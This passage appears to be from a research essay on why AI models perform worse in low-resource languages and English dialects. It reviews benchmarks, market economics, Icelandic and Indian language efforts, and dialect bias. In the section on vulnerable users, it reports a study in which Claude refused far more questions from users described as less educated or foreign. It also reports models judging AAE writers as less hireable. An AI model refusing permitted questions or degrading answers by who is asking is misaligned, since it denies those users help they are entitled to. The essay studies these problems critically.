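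Two models and three low-resource languages are weak evidence for a general rule, and agreement with English doesn't show that an answer is right. Arabic is also an odd choice of low-resource language, since it has hundreds of millions of speakers. But Grimbly found the same pattern in text models, where the gap between English and African languages widened as the models grew.

The gap between two languages can widen for a time even if one is only lagging behind the other. If a model improves first in English and later in Yorùbá, the gap grows until English nears the top of the scale, and then shrinks. OpenAI's scores fit this pattern. GPT-4 scored close to 90% in English but did little better than guessing in Yorùbá. GPT-4o then scored 34 points higher than GPT-4 in Yorùbá and 5 points higher in English.

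The lag explanation fits languages with almost no text less well. Chen and Jumelet used a grammar test, on which guessing scores 50%, to compare Google's open-weight Gemma 3 with its successor Gemma 4, before the training that turns each into a chatbot. The average rose from 66.7% to 68.6% in the 36 languages with the least web text, and from 98.6% to 98.9% in the seven with the most. The gap shrank by less than 2 points, from 31.9 to 30.3, although the low group had far more room to improve. That group includes dead languages, which no company would try to serve. But even TinyAya, which Cohere designed with low-resource languages in mind and which is much smaller than either Gemma model, scored only 62.1% in it.

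Chatbot training can undo part of what a model has learned. Across the largest models in six model families, it removed on average about 18% of the models' lead over random guessing in the languages with the least text, and 7% in those with the most. Chen and Jumelet point out that developers do this training mainly in languages that are already well served. A better general model may therefore lose some of its progress in small languages before the public can use it.

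### Competition in India and Africa

India is the clearest example of firms looking for new users. OpenAI introduced a 399-rupee plan there and within three months began giving new subscribers a free year of it. Google offered customers of Jio, India's largest mobile network, 18 free months of a paid Gemini plan. Such offers show that the firms want Indian customers, but serving those customers in English costs nothing extra, and English-speaking students and professionals may take up most of the offers. Misra and colleagues found no significant change from 2024 to 2025 in the gap in AI use between low-resource-language countries and others, though these offers came too late to affect much of that period.

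Tests are better evidence that a firm cares about quality in a language. In November 2025 OpenAI released IndQA, a set of 2,278 questions about Indian culture and daily life, written by Indian experts in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish. GPT-5 got only about 35% of them right, but that score can't be compared with results on ordinary tests because OpenAI deliberately kept questions that most of its models failed. The score still gives OpenAI's engineers something to improve. Anthropic now reports results on MILU, a test from the Indian research group AI4Bharat.

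Indian companies have competed more successfully on price than on accuracy. Sarvam 105B can handle a customer-support chat in Odia for about a fiftieth of what GPT-4o costs. But on *IndicDBBench*, its performance gap between English and Indian languages was slightly larger than those of two smaller OpenAI models. Sarvam has also used computing power from the Indian government's AI programme, so its low prices aren't purely a result of competition.

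Competition is less evident in African languages. In *NaijaFacts*, the two smaller models adapted to Nigerian or other African languages did no better than the large general ones. A local company with a smaller model may still win customers by charging less or by building a product around their needs, neither of which the test measured.

### How many speakers a market needs

Lower costs make more languages profitable, and a rough calculation shows how far this could go. In the example of the 20 million mostly poor users, the firm could collect at most $4.5 million a year after the cost of serving them, or 22.5 cents per user. If a firm could earn the same amount per user elsewhere, it would break even when

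users = yearly cost of supporting the language / $0.225.

| Yearly cost of supporting the language | Users needed |
|---|---|
| $5 million | 22 million |
| $1 million | 4.4 million |
| $100,000 | 440,000 |
| $10,000 | 44,000 |

At a cost of $5 million a year, a firm would need about a third of native Gujarati speakers, or nearly two thirds of Amharic speakers. At $1 million, it would need about 7% of Gujarati speakers or 13% of Amharic speakers. Competition could plausibly reach languages of this size within a few years if transfer between languages and cheaper adaptation keep reducing the work each language needs. A firm would still have to find users who would not have paid for the English version anyway.

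About half of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have fewer than 10,000 speakers. If every speaker of such a language signed up, an AI firm would collect at most $2,250 a year, which would barely pay for occasional testing by a native speaker. Wealth can partly make up for a small number of speakers. If half of the 70,000 Faroese speakers each brought in an extra $20 a year, a firm would have $700,000 to spend. Commercial models also score well in Maltese and Latvian, which have few speakers. But most very small languages have neither rich speakers nor a government that publishes in them.

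For those languages, the optimists can rely only on general progress, and the small gain from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 suggests that such progress is slow where there is hardly any text. Whitman's argument also applies most clearly here, because the speakers' combined willingness to pay may be less than the work costs. That is a good reason not to expect firms to support every language at their own expense. But a community may value its language for reasons that subscription prices don't reflect, and governments and charities already fund some language models on those grounds.

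## Do model scores follow the supply of text or the wealth of speakers?

If a shortage of text causes the gaps, models should score lowest in the languages with the least text, whatever their speakers earn. If the cause is firms' choice of markets, scores should rise with speakers' spending power. The two predictions often match, because richer economies produce more text. In August 2026, Hakimov and colleagues published scores for nine models in 30 languages and compared them with the amount of text available in each language and the size of its speakers' economy.

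The languages are the 24 official languages of the European Union plus Arabic, Chinese, Russian, Serbian, Turkish and Ukrainian. The smallest, Maltese, has about half a million speakers and less than a ten-thousandth as much text as English in public web corpora.

### Fourteen games in 30 languages

The models played 14 games instead of answering exam questions. In Taboo, for example, one player describes a word without using certain related words, and the other guesses it. Other games involve bargaining over objects, finding a way through a map described in words, or telling a partner how to redraw a simple picture. In two-player games, the same model plays both roles. A program passes on the messages, enforces the rules and calculates the score, so nobody has to write reference answers in 30 languages.

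Each model played 400 games per language, or 380 in Chinese, which has no five-letter words for Wordle. Its score in a language is

percentage of games completed within the rules × average quality of those games / 100.

In Maltese, GPT-5.4 completed 99.8% of its games with an average quality of 92.2, for a score of 92.0. In English it scored 91.8.

The two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 88.8 and 78.9 across the 30 languages. The best of the seven open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from China, averaged 62.6. Both commercial models beat every open-weight model in every language.

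### Measuring the economy behind a language

To compare scores with wealth, the team defined a language's "linguistic economic footprint" as

*LEF* = the sum of GDP × (speakers / population) over all countries where the language is official.

Romanian is official in Romania, where 79.6% of people speak it and GDP is $383 billion, and in Moldova, where the study counts everyone as a speaker and GDP is $18.2 billion. Its footprint is therefore

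$383 billion × 0.796 + $18.2 billion × 1 = $323 billion.

English has a footprint of $34.4 trillion, about 1,500 times the $22 billion footprint of Maltese.

The footprint is a rough guide to what a firm could earn. Like the GDP figures of Blasi and colleagues, it assumes that speakers of a language earn as much as other people in their country. It also counts a bilingual person's whole income under each language. Irish has a footprint of $132 billion because 22% of people in Ireland speak it, but nearly all of them also speak English. A firm that improved its model's Irish would therefore gain few customers it could not already serve in English. Ireland's GDP also includes large profits of foreign companies, which Irish speakers cannot spend.

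### What the scores follow

The table shows eight of the 30 languages, with the footprint in billions of dollars.

| Language | Footprint | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Average of the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 34,425 | 91.8 | 84.4 | 54.4 |
| German | 5,693 | 90.7 | 85.5 | 52.3 |
| Arabic | 2,444 | 79.1 | 69.1 | 42.2 |
| Romanian | 323 | 74.1 | 73.0 | 44.1 |
| Irish | 132 | 84.9 | 76.3 | 26.3 |
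| Bulgarian | 101 | 92.4 | 80.6 | 50.7 |
| Latvian | 42 | 91.8 | 79.9 | 44.7 |
| Maltese | 22 | 92.0 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

Hakimov and colleagues used rank correlations, which are 1 if two lists put the languages in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For the open-weight models, the correlation between scores and the amount of web text was 0.72. The seven correlations between their scores and the economic footprint ranged from 0.22 to 0.78, and only two were statistically significant. The commercial models' scores had little or no correlation with either text (0.03 and 0.06) or the footprint (−0.13 and −0.02).

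Text seems to be the better predictor for the open-weight models. But the 0.72 figure apparently describes the seven models together, while the footprint figures describe one model each. Averaging several models removes some chance variation in their scores, which tends to raise a correlation. Using the open-weight average throughout makes the comparison fairer. The last three figures below are not in the study but follow from its tables.

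| Measure | Correlation with the open-weight average |
|---|---|
| Amount of web text | 0.72 |
| Economic footprint | 0.60 |
| Number of speakers | 0.58 |
| Income per speaker | 0.06 |

With only 30 languages, a difference between 0.72 and 0.60 could easily be chance. The last two rows are more informative. Income per speaker (the footprint divided by the number of speakers), which Solatorio and colleagues also used, has almost no relation to the scores. So the footprint predicts the scores mainly because it is larger for languages with more speakers.

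That is some evidence against the idea that developers favour the rich, and it differs from what Blasi and colleagues found for research papers. The evidence is weak, though, because most of the 30 languages belong to fairly rich countries. Irish and Maltese also strongly affect the result, since their speakers have high incomes but their open-weight scores are poor. Without them, the correlation with income per speaker is about 0.25, which is still low.

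Irish and Bulgarian have similar footprints, but Irish has fewer than 2 billion words in the public corpora, while Bulgarian appears to have more than 30 billion. The open-weight models scored almost twice as high in Bulgarian. Missing data could explain this gap, but so could market incentives. Irish speakers already use English, so Irish is worth much less to a firm than its footprint suggests, and a firm that cared only about money would also put Bulgarian first.

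Irish and Maltese are a better comparison because both have fewer than 2 billion words of text and nearly all their speakers know English, but Irish has six times the economic footprint. The open-weight models did better in Maltese, so the larger economy did not give Irish higher scores.

### Why the commercial models do well in Maltese

GPT-5.4's score in Maltese shows that a model can do well in a language with very little public text. Hakimov and colleagues conclude that Irish and Maltese are "not intrinsically harder, only under-served", and that equal quality can't come from public web text. The scores don't establish the second point, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish what they train on. They could have done better than others with the same public text, or they could have had something else:

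- **Private data.** They may have licensed books and archives, or used conversations with their customers.
- **Scale.** Larger models tend to gain more from training in other languages, and the commercial models may be larger or have had more training.
- **Deliberate effort.** They may have paid for Maltese answers and tests, cleaned the public text more carefully, or used one model to write training text for another.

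Size alone does not guarantee a high score. Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, averaged 40.5, while Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion, averaged 50.3. Open-weight models can also do well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, scored 64.3 in Maltese and 64.8 in English, though only 37.8 in Irish.

The EU may have helped by publishing its laws in every official language, which gives Maltese far more professionally translated text than most languages with half a million speakers. Irish became a full working language of the EU only in 2022, so its collection has had less time to grow. The quality and type of text may therefore matter as much as the number of words.

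These results are also hard to reconcile with a simple market-size explanation. A firm that spent in proportion to revenue would spend almost nothing on Maltese, especially since English is also an official language of Malta. Defenders of the explanation could reply that Maltese benefits from work on larger languages, or that firms want to sell to European institutions, which have to deal with citizens in all 24 languages. Either reply may be right, but the study tests neither. Maltese scores are not evidence for the market explanation if it can account for good and bad scores equally well.

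Models' results in their developers' home languages are similarly mixed. Two of the three Chinese models, Qwen3.6 and GLM-5.2, scored highest in Chinese, but Chinese was only DeepSeek's tenth-best language. French was the ninth-best language for the model from Mistral, a French company. GPT-5.4 scored 91.3 in Chinese, 20 points more than any Chinese model. Being close to a market may influence which languages a developer's model does best in, but the model's general strength made a much larger difference.

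### Equal scores at unequal prices

With GPT-5.4, the 400 games cost $24.70 in English and $33.10 in Maltese, so a Maltese user would pay 34% more for the same performance. Across all models, the median non-English language cost 31% more than English and scored 10% lower. Irish was the worst case. The median model cost 2.2 times as much in Irish as in English and achieved 58% of the English score.

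The token premium explains only part of the extra cost. Latvian and Lithuanian take a similar number of tokens per word, but with GPT-5.4 Latvian cost 30% more than English and Lithuanian 117% more. Longer prompts or longer games could explain the difference. Some models also look cheap because they break the rules early and so use fewer tokens.

### How far to trust the games

Each model played only once in each language, with a setting that makes its answers vary from run to run, so small differences in score mean little. GPT-5.2 translated the game instructions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected them. Neither played the games, but the commercial models that did come from the same two companies, and the wording may suit them better than it suits the other models. Native speakers checked the translations in only six languages: German, Russian, Chinese, Turkish, Greek and Hungarian.

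Some odd scores probably reflect faults in the test software. In a game where one player describes an object and the other picks it out, GPT-5.4 scored 100 in 25 languages but only 3 in Irish. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97 in Irish on the same game, so the Irish translation was playable, and the program was probably rejecting GPT-5.4's answers because of their format. With a normal result on this game, GPT-5.4's overall Irish score would rise from 84.9 to about 91.

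A similar fault affects some of the study's own comparisons. In Clean Up, a game about sorting objects, every model scored close to zero in Spanish and Portuguese, though GPT-5.4 scored 99 or 100 in all the other languages. Hakimov and colleagues note that a few games almost never worked in some languages, and blame the program that reads the answers. They also point out that Serbian outscored Spanish with a seventieth of the text, and Croatian outscored Portuguese with a tenth. Those leads are 1.3 and 2.4 points, but the broken game lowered the Spanish and Portuguese scores by roughly 3 points each, so both leads would probably disappear without it.

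The same game also weakened the correlations with wealth, because Spanish and Portuguese have large footprints. Without those two languages, the scores of four of the seven open-weight models correlate significantly with footprint, up from two, though one of the four is only just significant. The commercial models' correlations stay close to zero, at −0.07 and 0.14.

The correlations are also low because many of the games are too easy for GPT-5.4. It scored at least 95 in 25 or more languages on seven of the 14 games. A test can't show a gap between languages if a model gets nearly full marks in all of them.

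Playing against itself may also hide a model's mistakes. If a model uses a wrong Maltese word in a clue, a Maltese speaker might not understand it, but its partner may, because the partner is the same model and makes the same mistake. In *Irish-BLiMP* (2025), a test of Irish grammar, three native speakers picked the correct sentence of a pair 90% of the time on average, and models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse. A high score in the Irish games therefore does not mean a model writes good Irish.

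### Languages outside Europe

None of the 30 languages is from sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia, home to the most widely spoken languages with little text. *Global PIQA* (2025) covers many of these languages. For one part of the test, two English speakers wrote 103 questions about everyday matters, such as how objects behave when moved or heated. Native speakers then corrected machine translations of the questions into 131 language varieties. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%.

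In all but six of these varieties, the best model for the language scored at least 90%. The best open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, was much more uneven, averaging 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in sub-Saharan African ones. In the European games, too, the strongest commercial models did well in most languages and the open-weight models fell behind.

The pattern does not hold in some smaller Nigerian languages. The best scores were 66% in Urhobo, 60% in Isoko, 37% in Idoma and 33% in Ekpeye. Idoma probably has more speakers than Maltese, so a small population can't explain why models do so much worse in Idoma than in Maltese. But Maltese speakers are much richer and have a state, newspapers and EU translators that produce text in their language, so this comparison can't separate the effect of text supply from the effect of speakers' wealth.

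A model can work well in a language and still lack everyday local knowledge. In another part of *Global PIQA*, native speakers wrote their own questions, often about local food and customs. The best score in Lingala, a language of the two Congos, was 92% on the translated questions and 72% on the local ones. The local questions may be harder, but a firm that relied on the translated test would probably overestimate its model's usefulness in Kinshasa.

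Other studies also find that models do better where there is more text, but they run into the same difficulty:

- *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) asked three models about the features of nearly 2,500 languages. All three did worse on languages with little digital presence, and greater capacity did not make up for missing data.
- *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested whether models could form plurals correctly. The number of speakers predicted accuracy better than the complexity of the grammar did.
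- In their comprehension test, Moskvina and colleagues found that the size of a language mattered much more if it did not use the Latin alphabet.

A language with more speakers has both more writers and more customers, so we can't tell from its size which of them matters. The effects of internet use and income are just as hard to separate. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) compared models' estimates of public opinion with surveys in many countries. Internet use explained 8% to 24% of the differences in accuracy between countries, depending on the model, and GDP per head explained 11% to 27%.

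The link between model scores and the supply of text may be weakening as models improve. Bush and colleagues cite a study of how closely models' answers matched the values that people in different societies express in surveys. A language's digital resources explained 72% of the differences in this match for GPT-4 Turbo and 44% for GPT-4o.

Icelandic and Swahili would be a better pair for separating the causes. Icelandic has more web text, but the combined economy of Swahili speakers is larger than Iceland's. Models should do better in Swahili if total market value matters most, and in Icelandic if text does. Better scores in Icelandic could still arise because each Icelander can pay more, so it would help to add a third language, such as one with as much text as Icelandic but poorer speakers. The comparison would also need a test that is hard enough to challenge the best models and equally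 natural in every language.

### Icelandic before and after 2023

Following one language over time avoids some of these problems, since its grammar and alphabet stay the same. Icelandic is a useful case because a government and an AI firm both made a special effort to improve how well models handle it.

The Government of Iceland dates its efforts to 2014, when parliament voted unanimously to address the position of Icelandic in the digital age. A public programme paid for language data and software from 2019 to 2023. In spring 2022 Iceland's president and ministers visited the United States and met Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. As a result, Icelandic became the first language other than English to feature in the development of GPT-4, according to the government's press release *Head start for Icelandic*.

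Icelandic was included early because Iceland's government asked and had people ready to do the work. Neither the supply of text nor market size explains the choice, since dozens of languages had more of both, and most of Iceland's 370,000 or so people speak English or another second language.

OpenAI's web article *Government of Iceland* describes an effort to improve GPT-4's Icelandic. Miðeind, an Icelandic language-technology company, had first trained GPT-3 further on 300,000 Icelandic examples, but the model still could not write correct Icelandic. For GPT-4, Miðeind assembled 40 volunteers, who gave the model prompts, chose the best of four answers to each and edited it into an ideal one. OpenAI used the results for further training. OpenAI says this method can produce results with as few as 100 examples, but the article gives no scores from before and after the training, and its sample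 answer from after the first round still needed several corrections.

Miðeind has since published scores for many models on its *Icelandic LLM leaderboard*. The quality of the tests varies. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) checked samples from 12 Icelandic tests and found no valid questions in the sample from one machine-translated test. In another test, supposedly translated by people, the country Turkey had become *kalkúnn*, the bird. The best test was WinoGrande-IS, which people translated and adapted to Iceland. Its sample contained no seriously flawed questions. Models choose between two ways of filling a gap in a sentence, so guessing scores 50%.

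| Model | Score on WinoGrande-IS |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 85.4% |
| GPT-5 | 94.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | 55.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.3% |

OpenAI's models went from guessing to a good score after the Icelandic project. But Anthropic had announced no comparable project, and its models improved just as much. A common way to estimate the effect of such a project is to subtract the improvement that happened without it:

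(85.4 − 52.0) − (91.3 − 55.1) = 33.4 − 36.2 = −2.8 points.

By this calculation the project had no benefit, but the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic could have used language data from Iceland's public programme, or paid for Icelandic data without announcing it. The two companies' models also differ in many other ways. Choosing a word to fill a gap tests understanding more than the correct grammar and natural style that the volunteers were trying to improve.

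Later Claude models provide more convincing evidence that developers' decisions matter. *Miðeind at WMT25 General Machine Translation Task and Terminology Translation Task* (Ingólfsdóttir, Jónsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still better at Icelandic than the newer Claude 4 models. The supply of Icelandic text had not shrunk, and Icelanders had not become much poorer, so neither can explain the decline. The cause must have been something in how Anthropic built the newer models, though the effect may have been unintended.

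Ingólfsdóttir and colleagues also showed how much a local team can add. Their translation system combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they did not have to train further, with an Icelandic dictionary and a program that corrects grammar. In a 2025 competition, it came third for English-to-Icelandic translation, behind a human translator and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Claude 4 on its own ranked between eighth and tenth.

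Training on Icelandic text helps too. *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) compares small models that analyse text instead of writing it. When judging whether Icelandic sentences are acceptable, an older Icelandic model scored 73.6 and a model trained on a very large number of languages scored 50.1, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. On simpler tasks, such as finding names, the multilingual models were nearly as good as the Icelandic ones. Extra work on one language seems to matter most for the finer points of grammar, which many international tests don't cover.

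Cost figures for such work are rare. Miðeind reports that TrustLLM, an EU project to build a model for Germanic languages, received €7 million over three years, of which the company and the University of Iceland share about a fifth. Their share is roughly €1.4 million, or nearly €4 for each person in Iceland. The same sum spread over 95 million Swahili speakers would be about 1.5 cents each.

### Indian languages before and after

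Telugu's token premium fell sharply in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The amount of Telugu text can't have grown nearly as fast, so the old vocabulary, more than any shortage of text, caused most of the premium.

The cause of the improved accuracy is harder to identify. Between October 2024 and September 2025, by Anthropic's own figures, its Sonnet models closed 69% of their gap with English in Hindi, 45% in Swahili and 42% in Yorùbá. Hindi could have improved faster because the company was working harder for Indian customers, or because Hindi had more text to learn from. Researchers could check by comparing two Indian languages with similar amounts of text, to see whether one improves faster after a firm starts testing its models in that language but not the other.

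### What data would settle the question

The dispute is about both what limits a model's quality in a language and why firms have not removed that limit, and the two questions need different data.

Without a firm's help, researchers could test what limits quality by training models on less text than is available. Danish has plenty of text, and its speakers are rich. A team could train one model on all the Danish text and another on a sample that matches the available Irish text in amount and kind. If the second model did about as badly in Danish as a similar model does in Irish, a shortage of text would be enough to explain the Irish score. If it did much better, the team would have to look at other causes, such as the quality of the text or the difficulty of the language.

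A second experiment could compare extra text with other kinds of effort. Researchers would take 40 low-resource languages and divide them at random into four groups of ten:

| | No extra text | Extra text |
|---|---|---|
| **No native-speaker raters** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Native-speaker raters** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Each group that received extra text, raters, or both would get the same budget per language for each resource. If only the groups with extra text improved, text would be the bottleneck. If raters alone produced a large improvement, developers could do much more with the text they already have. A university could run this experiment on an open-weight model, though the results might not hold for the largest commercial models.

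Explaining firms' decisions would require their own records. For each language and each version of a model, researchers would need:

- the amount of public, private and machine-written text used in training, and how often the model saw it;
- spending on data, raters and tests;
- the extra revenue that the firm expected from improving the language;
- scores on a common test that native speakers wrote or checked.

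With these figures, researchers could compare languages with the same amount of available text but different expected revenue. If firms spent more on the higher-revenue languages, and quality rose with spending, that would strongly support the segment-choice explanation. If spending had little to do with revenue among languages with equal text, that would cast serious doubt on it. Steady improvement in languages where neither text nor spending had grown would suggest that their lag is temporary.

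Outsiders can estimate how much of an open-weight model's training text is in each language. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) describes having the model generate 100,000 pieces of text and using each language's share of them as the estimate. The method assumes that languages appear in the output in roughly the same proportions as in the training text. The estimate is imprecise for rare languages, because a language that makes up 0.01% of the output would appear only about ten times. The method also can't show how much a firm spent or expected to earn.

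Expected revenue is the figure firms are least likely to publish, and actual revenue is a poor substitute because it partly reflects past investment. Researchers could instead study a sudden change in a market's value, such as a government agreeing to buy AI services in one language, and check whether firms then improved their models faster in that language than in others with a similar amount of text.

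## Why dialect speakers get worse results within well-served languages

Many people who speak a dialect of English do not get good results from AI models, even though English has more web text than any other language and its speakers include most of the AI industry's best customers. The supply of text and the wealth of the market therefore do not fully determine how well a model works. Comparing dialects of English is also cleaner than comparing Icelandic with Swahili, because the script is the same and a model can draw on everything it has learned from other English text.

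Most of the research concerns African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak and that some studies call African American Vernacular English (AAVE). *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) puts the number of speakers at over 30 million. In AAE, "he be working" means that he usually works, while "he working" means that he is working now. Speakers leave out "is" only where standard English allows a contraction, so they can say "he tired" for "he's tired" but keep the "is" in "I know where he is".

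### The same questions in two kinds of English

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave eight models 1,200 questions on programming, logic, arithmetic and planning, each in Standard American English and in AAE. AAE speakers had rewritten the questions for an earlier test called ReDial. The table shows the scores of six of the models when they could reason step by step.

| Model | Standard | AAE | Extra mistakes in AAE |
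|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 34% |
| Qwen3, larger version | 92.3% | 87.9% | 57% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 73.7% | 69.3% | 17% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 66.7% | 65.1% | 5% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 55.9% | 50.2% | 13% |

Yang also tested each model without step-by-step reasoning. In all 16 comparisons, the model scored 1.5 to 5.7 points lower in AAE. GPT-5.5 lost 3 points, close to the 4 points that models trained mainly on English lost in Kazakh, although the two tests used different questions.

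*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested three older and smaller models on six English dialects. It reports losses of up to 20%, but only among questions that the model had answered correctly in standard English. Any rewording turns some right answers into wrong ones and some wrong answers into right ones, and this method leaves out the gains. Gemma 2B, for example, lost 16% of its right answers on one exam when the questions were in African American English (AAE), yet its overall score rose by 0.1 points. GPT-4o-mini's overall score fell by between 0.7 and 2.3 points in AAE on the three tests.

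A few grammatical patterns caused much of the drop in performance. Pan and colleagues singled out three: leaving out "is" or "are", using "it" where standard English has "there" ("it's a store on the corner"), and "y'all". On questions where one of these could occur, that pattern alone accounted for at least 45% of the drop. A developer could therefore reduce the drop by training on examples of a few constructions.

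### Tokens, training and rewards

Yang looked for the cause at each stage of building a model, starting with how text is split into tokens. "Building" may be one token while "buildin'" takes three, so AAE text needs about 0.07 more tokens per word. To test whether this causes the errors, Yang made nine smaller open-weight models read the questions one character at a time, which splits both varieties the same way. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, about what chance would produce. The way a model splits words when it answers is therefore not the main cause. Tokenization could still have contributed during training, because all nine models had learned English with their usual vocabularies.

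Singaporean English is also evidence against token counts as the explanation. It needs fewer tokens than the standard variety, probably because its grammar omits many short words, but performance fell the most for it on two of the three tests that Pan and colleagues used. Yang notes that the dialects with extra tokens are spoken by groups with below-average incomes in the United States, but with only five dialects, that pattern is weak evidence that developers favour the rich.

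For pre-training, Yang measured how training on each text would change a model's parameters. A similarity of 1 means that two texts would move the parameters in exactly the same direction.

| Texts compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Two unrelated questions in standard English | 0.57 |
| A question and a copy with 15% of its characters deleted | 0.36 |
| A question in standard English and in AAE | 0.35 |

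By this measure, changing the dialect mattered more than changing the subject. But the unrelated questions come from the same test, and some share whole sentences of instructions, which probably raises their similarity. The models also predicted AAE less well, giving each token on average a little over half the probability they gave tokens in the standard version.

After pre-training, many developers use a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score a chatbot's answers. Yang gave ten reward models the same correct answer to the standard and AAE versions of each question. Most scored the answer differently depending on the version, but the differences were small and their direction varied by subject. Answers scored higher with the standard version in programming and with the AAE version in planning. These reward models would not consistently bias a chatbot against AAE, but they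 would not correct an existing bias either.

In a final test, Yang compared AAE with random typing errors and with translations into other languages. Those changes lowered the models' accuracy by between 0.04 and 1.23 points, while AAE lowered it by 3.09. Yang concludes that the gap builds up at every stage. The experiments support this only in part, because Yang examined only finished models, so they can't show when the problem began or which change to training would remove it.

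### How models judge the writer

A model can also understand a message and still rate its writer unfairly. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts, each in standard English and in AAE with the same content. The models came from nine organisations and included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are the average differences in the share of "yes" answers:

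| Question about the text or writer | AAE compared with standard | Models showing the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Worth hiring | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

Many employers would also call AAE unprofessional, so the first result may partly be an accurate reflection of other people's attitudes. That accuracy doesn't reduce the harm to an applicant who loses a job because a model has learned those attitudes.

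Names had the opposite effect from dialect. When Törnberg put typically Black or typically white names into otherwise identical biographies, all 19 models rated the people with Black names as slightly more hireable. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected bias based on names, which outsiders can check most easily, but not bias based on dialect.

Employers usually compare candidates, and comparison can increase a model's bias against dialect speakers. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets, each with a version in African American English and one in standard English, for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap in ratings was wider when the models saw both versions together, though not in every version of Llama. Training one small model to give both tweets the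 same score narrowed the gap for some traits, but this did not reliably carry over to side-by-side ratings.

Second-language speakers and people with little schooling have had similar problems. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) kept each question the same and changed only a short description of the person asking. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 were all less accurate on a test of common misconceptions when the description suggested little education or poor English. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions from users described as less educated and foreign, compared with under 4% when it had no description. These models are now old, and few people introduce themselves this way, but chatbots that remember past conversations may collect the same information.

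In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) varied the fluency of real requests for writing help and gave them to 34 open-weight models. The models echoed users' weak vocabulary and organisation, though not their spelling mistakes, and gave noticeably worse responses to the least fluent requests. People who ask for help because their English is weak may therefore get worse help.

### Where the dialect text comes from

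Real AAE with an exact standard equivalent is rare, so researchers usually have to create one version from the other.

| Test | Source of the AAE |
|---|---|
| Yang, accuracy | AAE speakers rewrote standard questions |
| Yang, token counts across five dialects | A program applied grammar rules |
| Pan and colleagues | A program applied grammar rules |
| Törnberg | Texts written to a list of AAE features |
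| Kondapally and colleagues | Real tweets, which people rewrote in standard English |
| *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* | Real tweets, which Gemini translated into standard English |

Synthetic AAE can make the performance loss look smaller or larger than it is. In the ReDial study, rule-generated questions lowered scores considerably less than questions rewritten by AAE speakers, so Pan and colleagues may understate the loss. Törnberg's texts could overstate it if they contain more dialect features than people use when introducing themselves. Tweets are authentic, but they are often more stylised than ordinary conversation.

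*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) avoided these problems by using recorded interviews between people who knew each other well. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason first, it scored 0.91 at spotting five features of AAE grammar in the transcripts, on a scale where 1 means no missed features and no false alarms. At least one commercial model has therefore learned a good deal about AAE grammar, so a simple lack of exposure is less likely to explain the errors.

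### Speech recognition

Speech systems have a longer record of this problem. Researchers measure it with the

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken.

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft and found almost twice the error rate for Black speakers as for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases. They therefore traced it mainly to the part of the software that interprets sounds, rather than to differences in grammar or vocabulary.

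Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, tested five speech recognition systems on 10,036 utterances from 223 AAE speakers. They studied the effects of leaving out "is" or "are" and of shortening the end of a word, as in "tes'" for "test". A missing "is" or "are" raised the error rate of the whole utterance, while a shortened ending mostly affected only the word itself. Larger or better-trained versions made fewer errors overall, but the effect of each feature did not consistently shrink.

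Gaps between accents have been similarly slow to narrow. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, mostly of people who speak English as a second language. In each set, they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between Irish and southern British English, to 26, between Vietnamese-accented and mainstream American English. It narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets.

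Measuring the gap with the worst-served accent makes it look large, and some of the systems were built for other purposes, such as covering more than a thousand languages. A user who always chose the best system for their accent may have seen more progress. Neither study repeats the 2020 comparison of Black and white speakers on current commercial products, so the error rate for Black speakers may no longer be twice that for white speakers.

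### Arabic and Swahili

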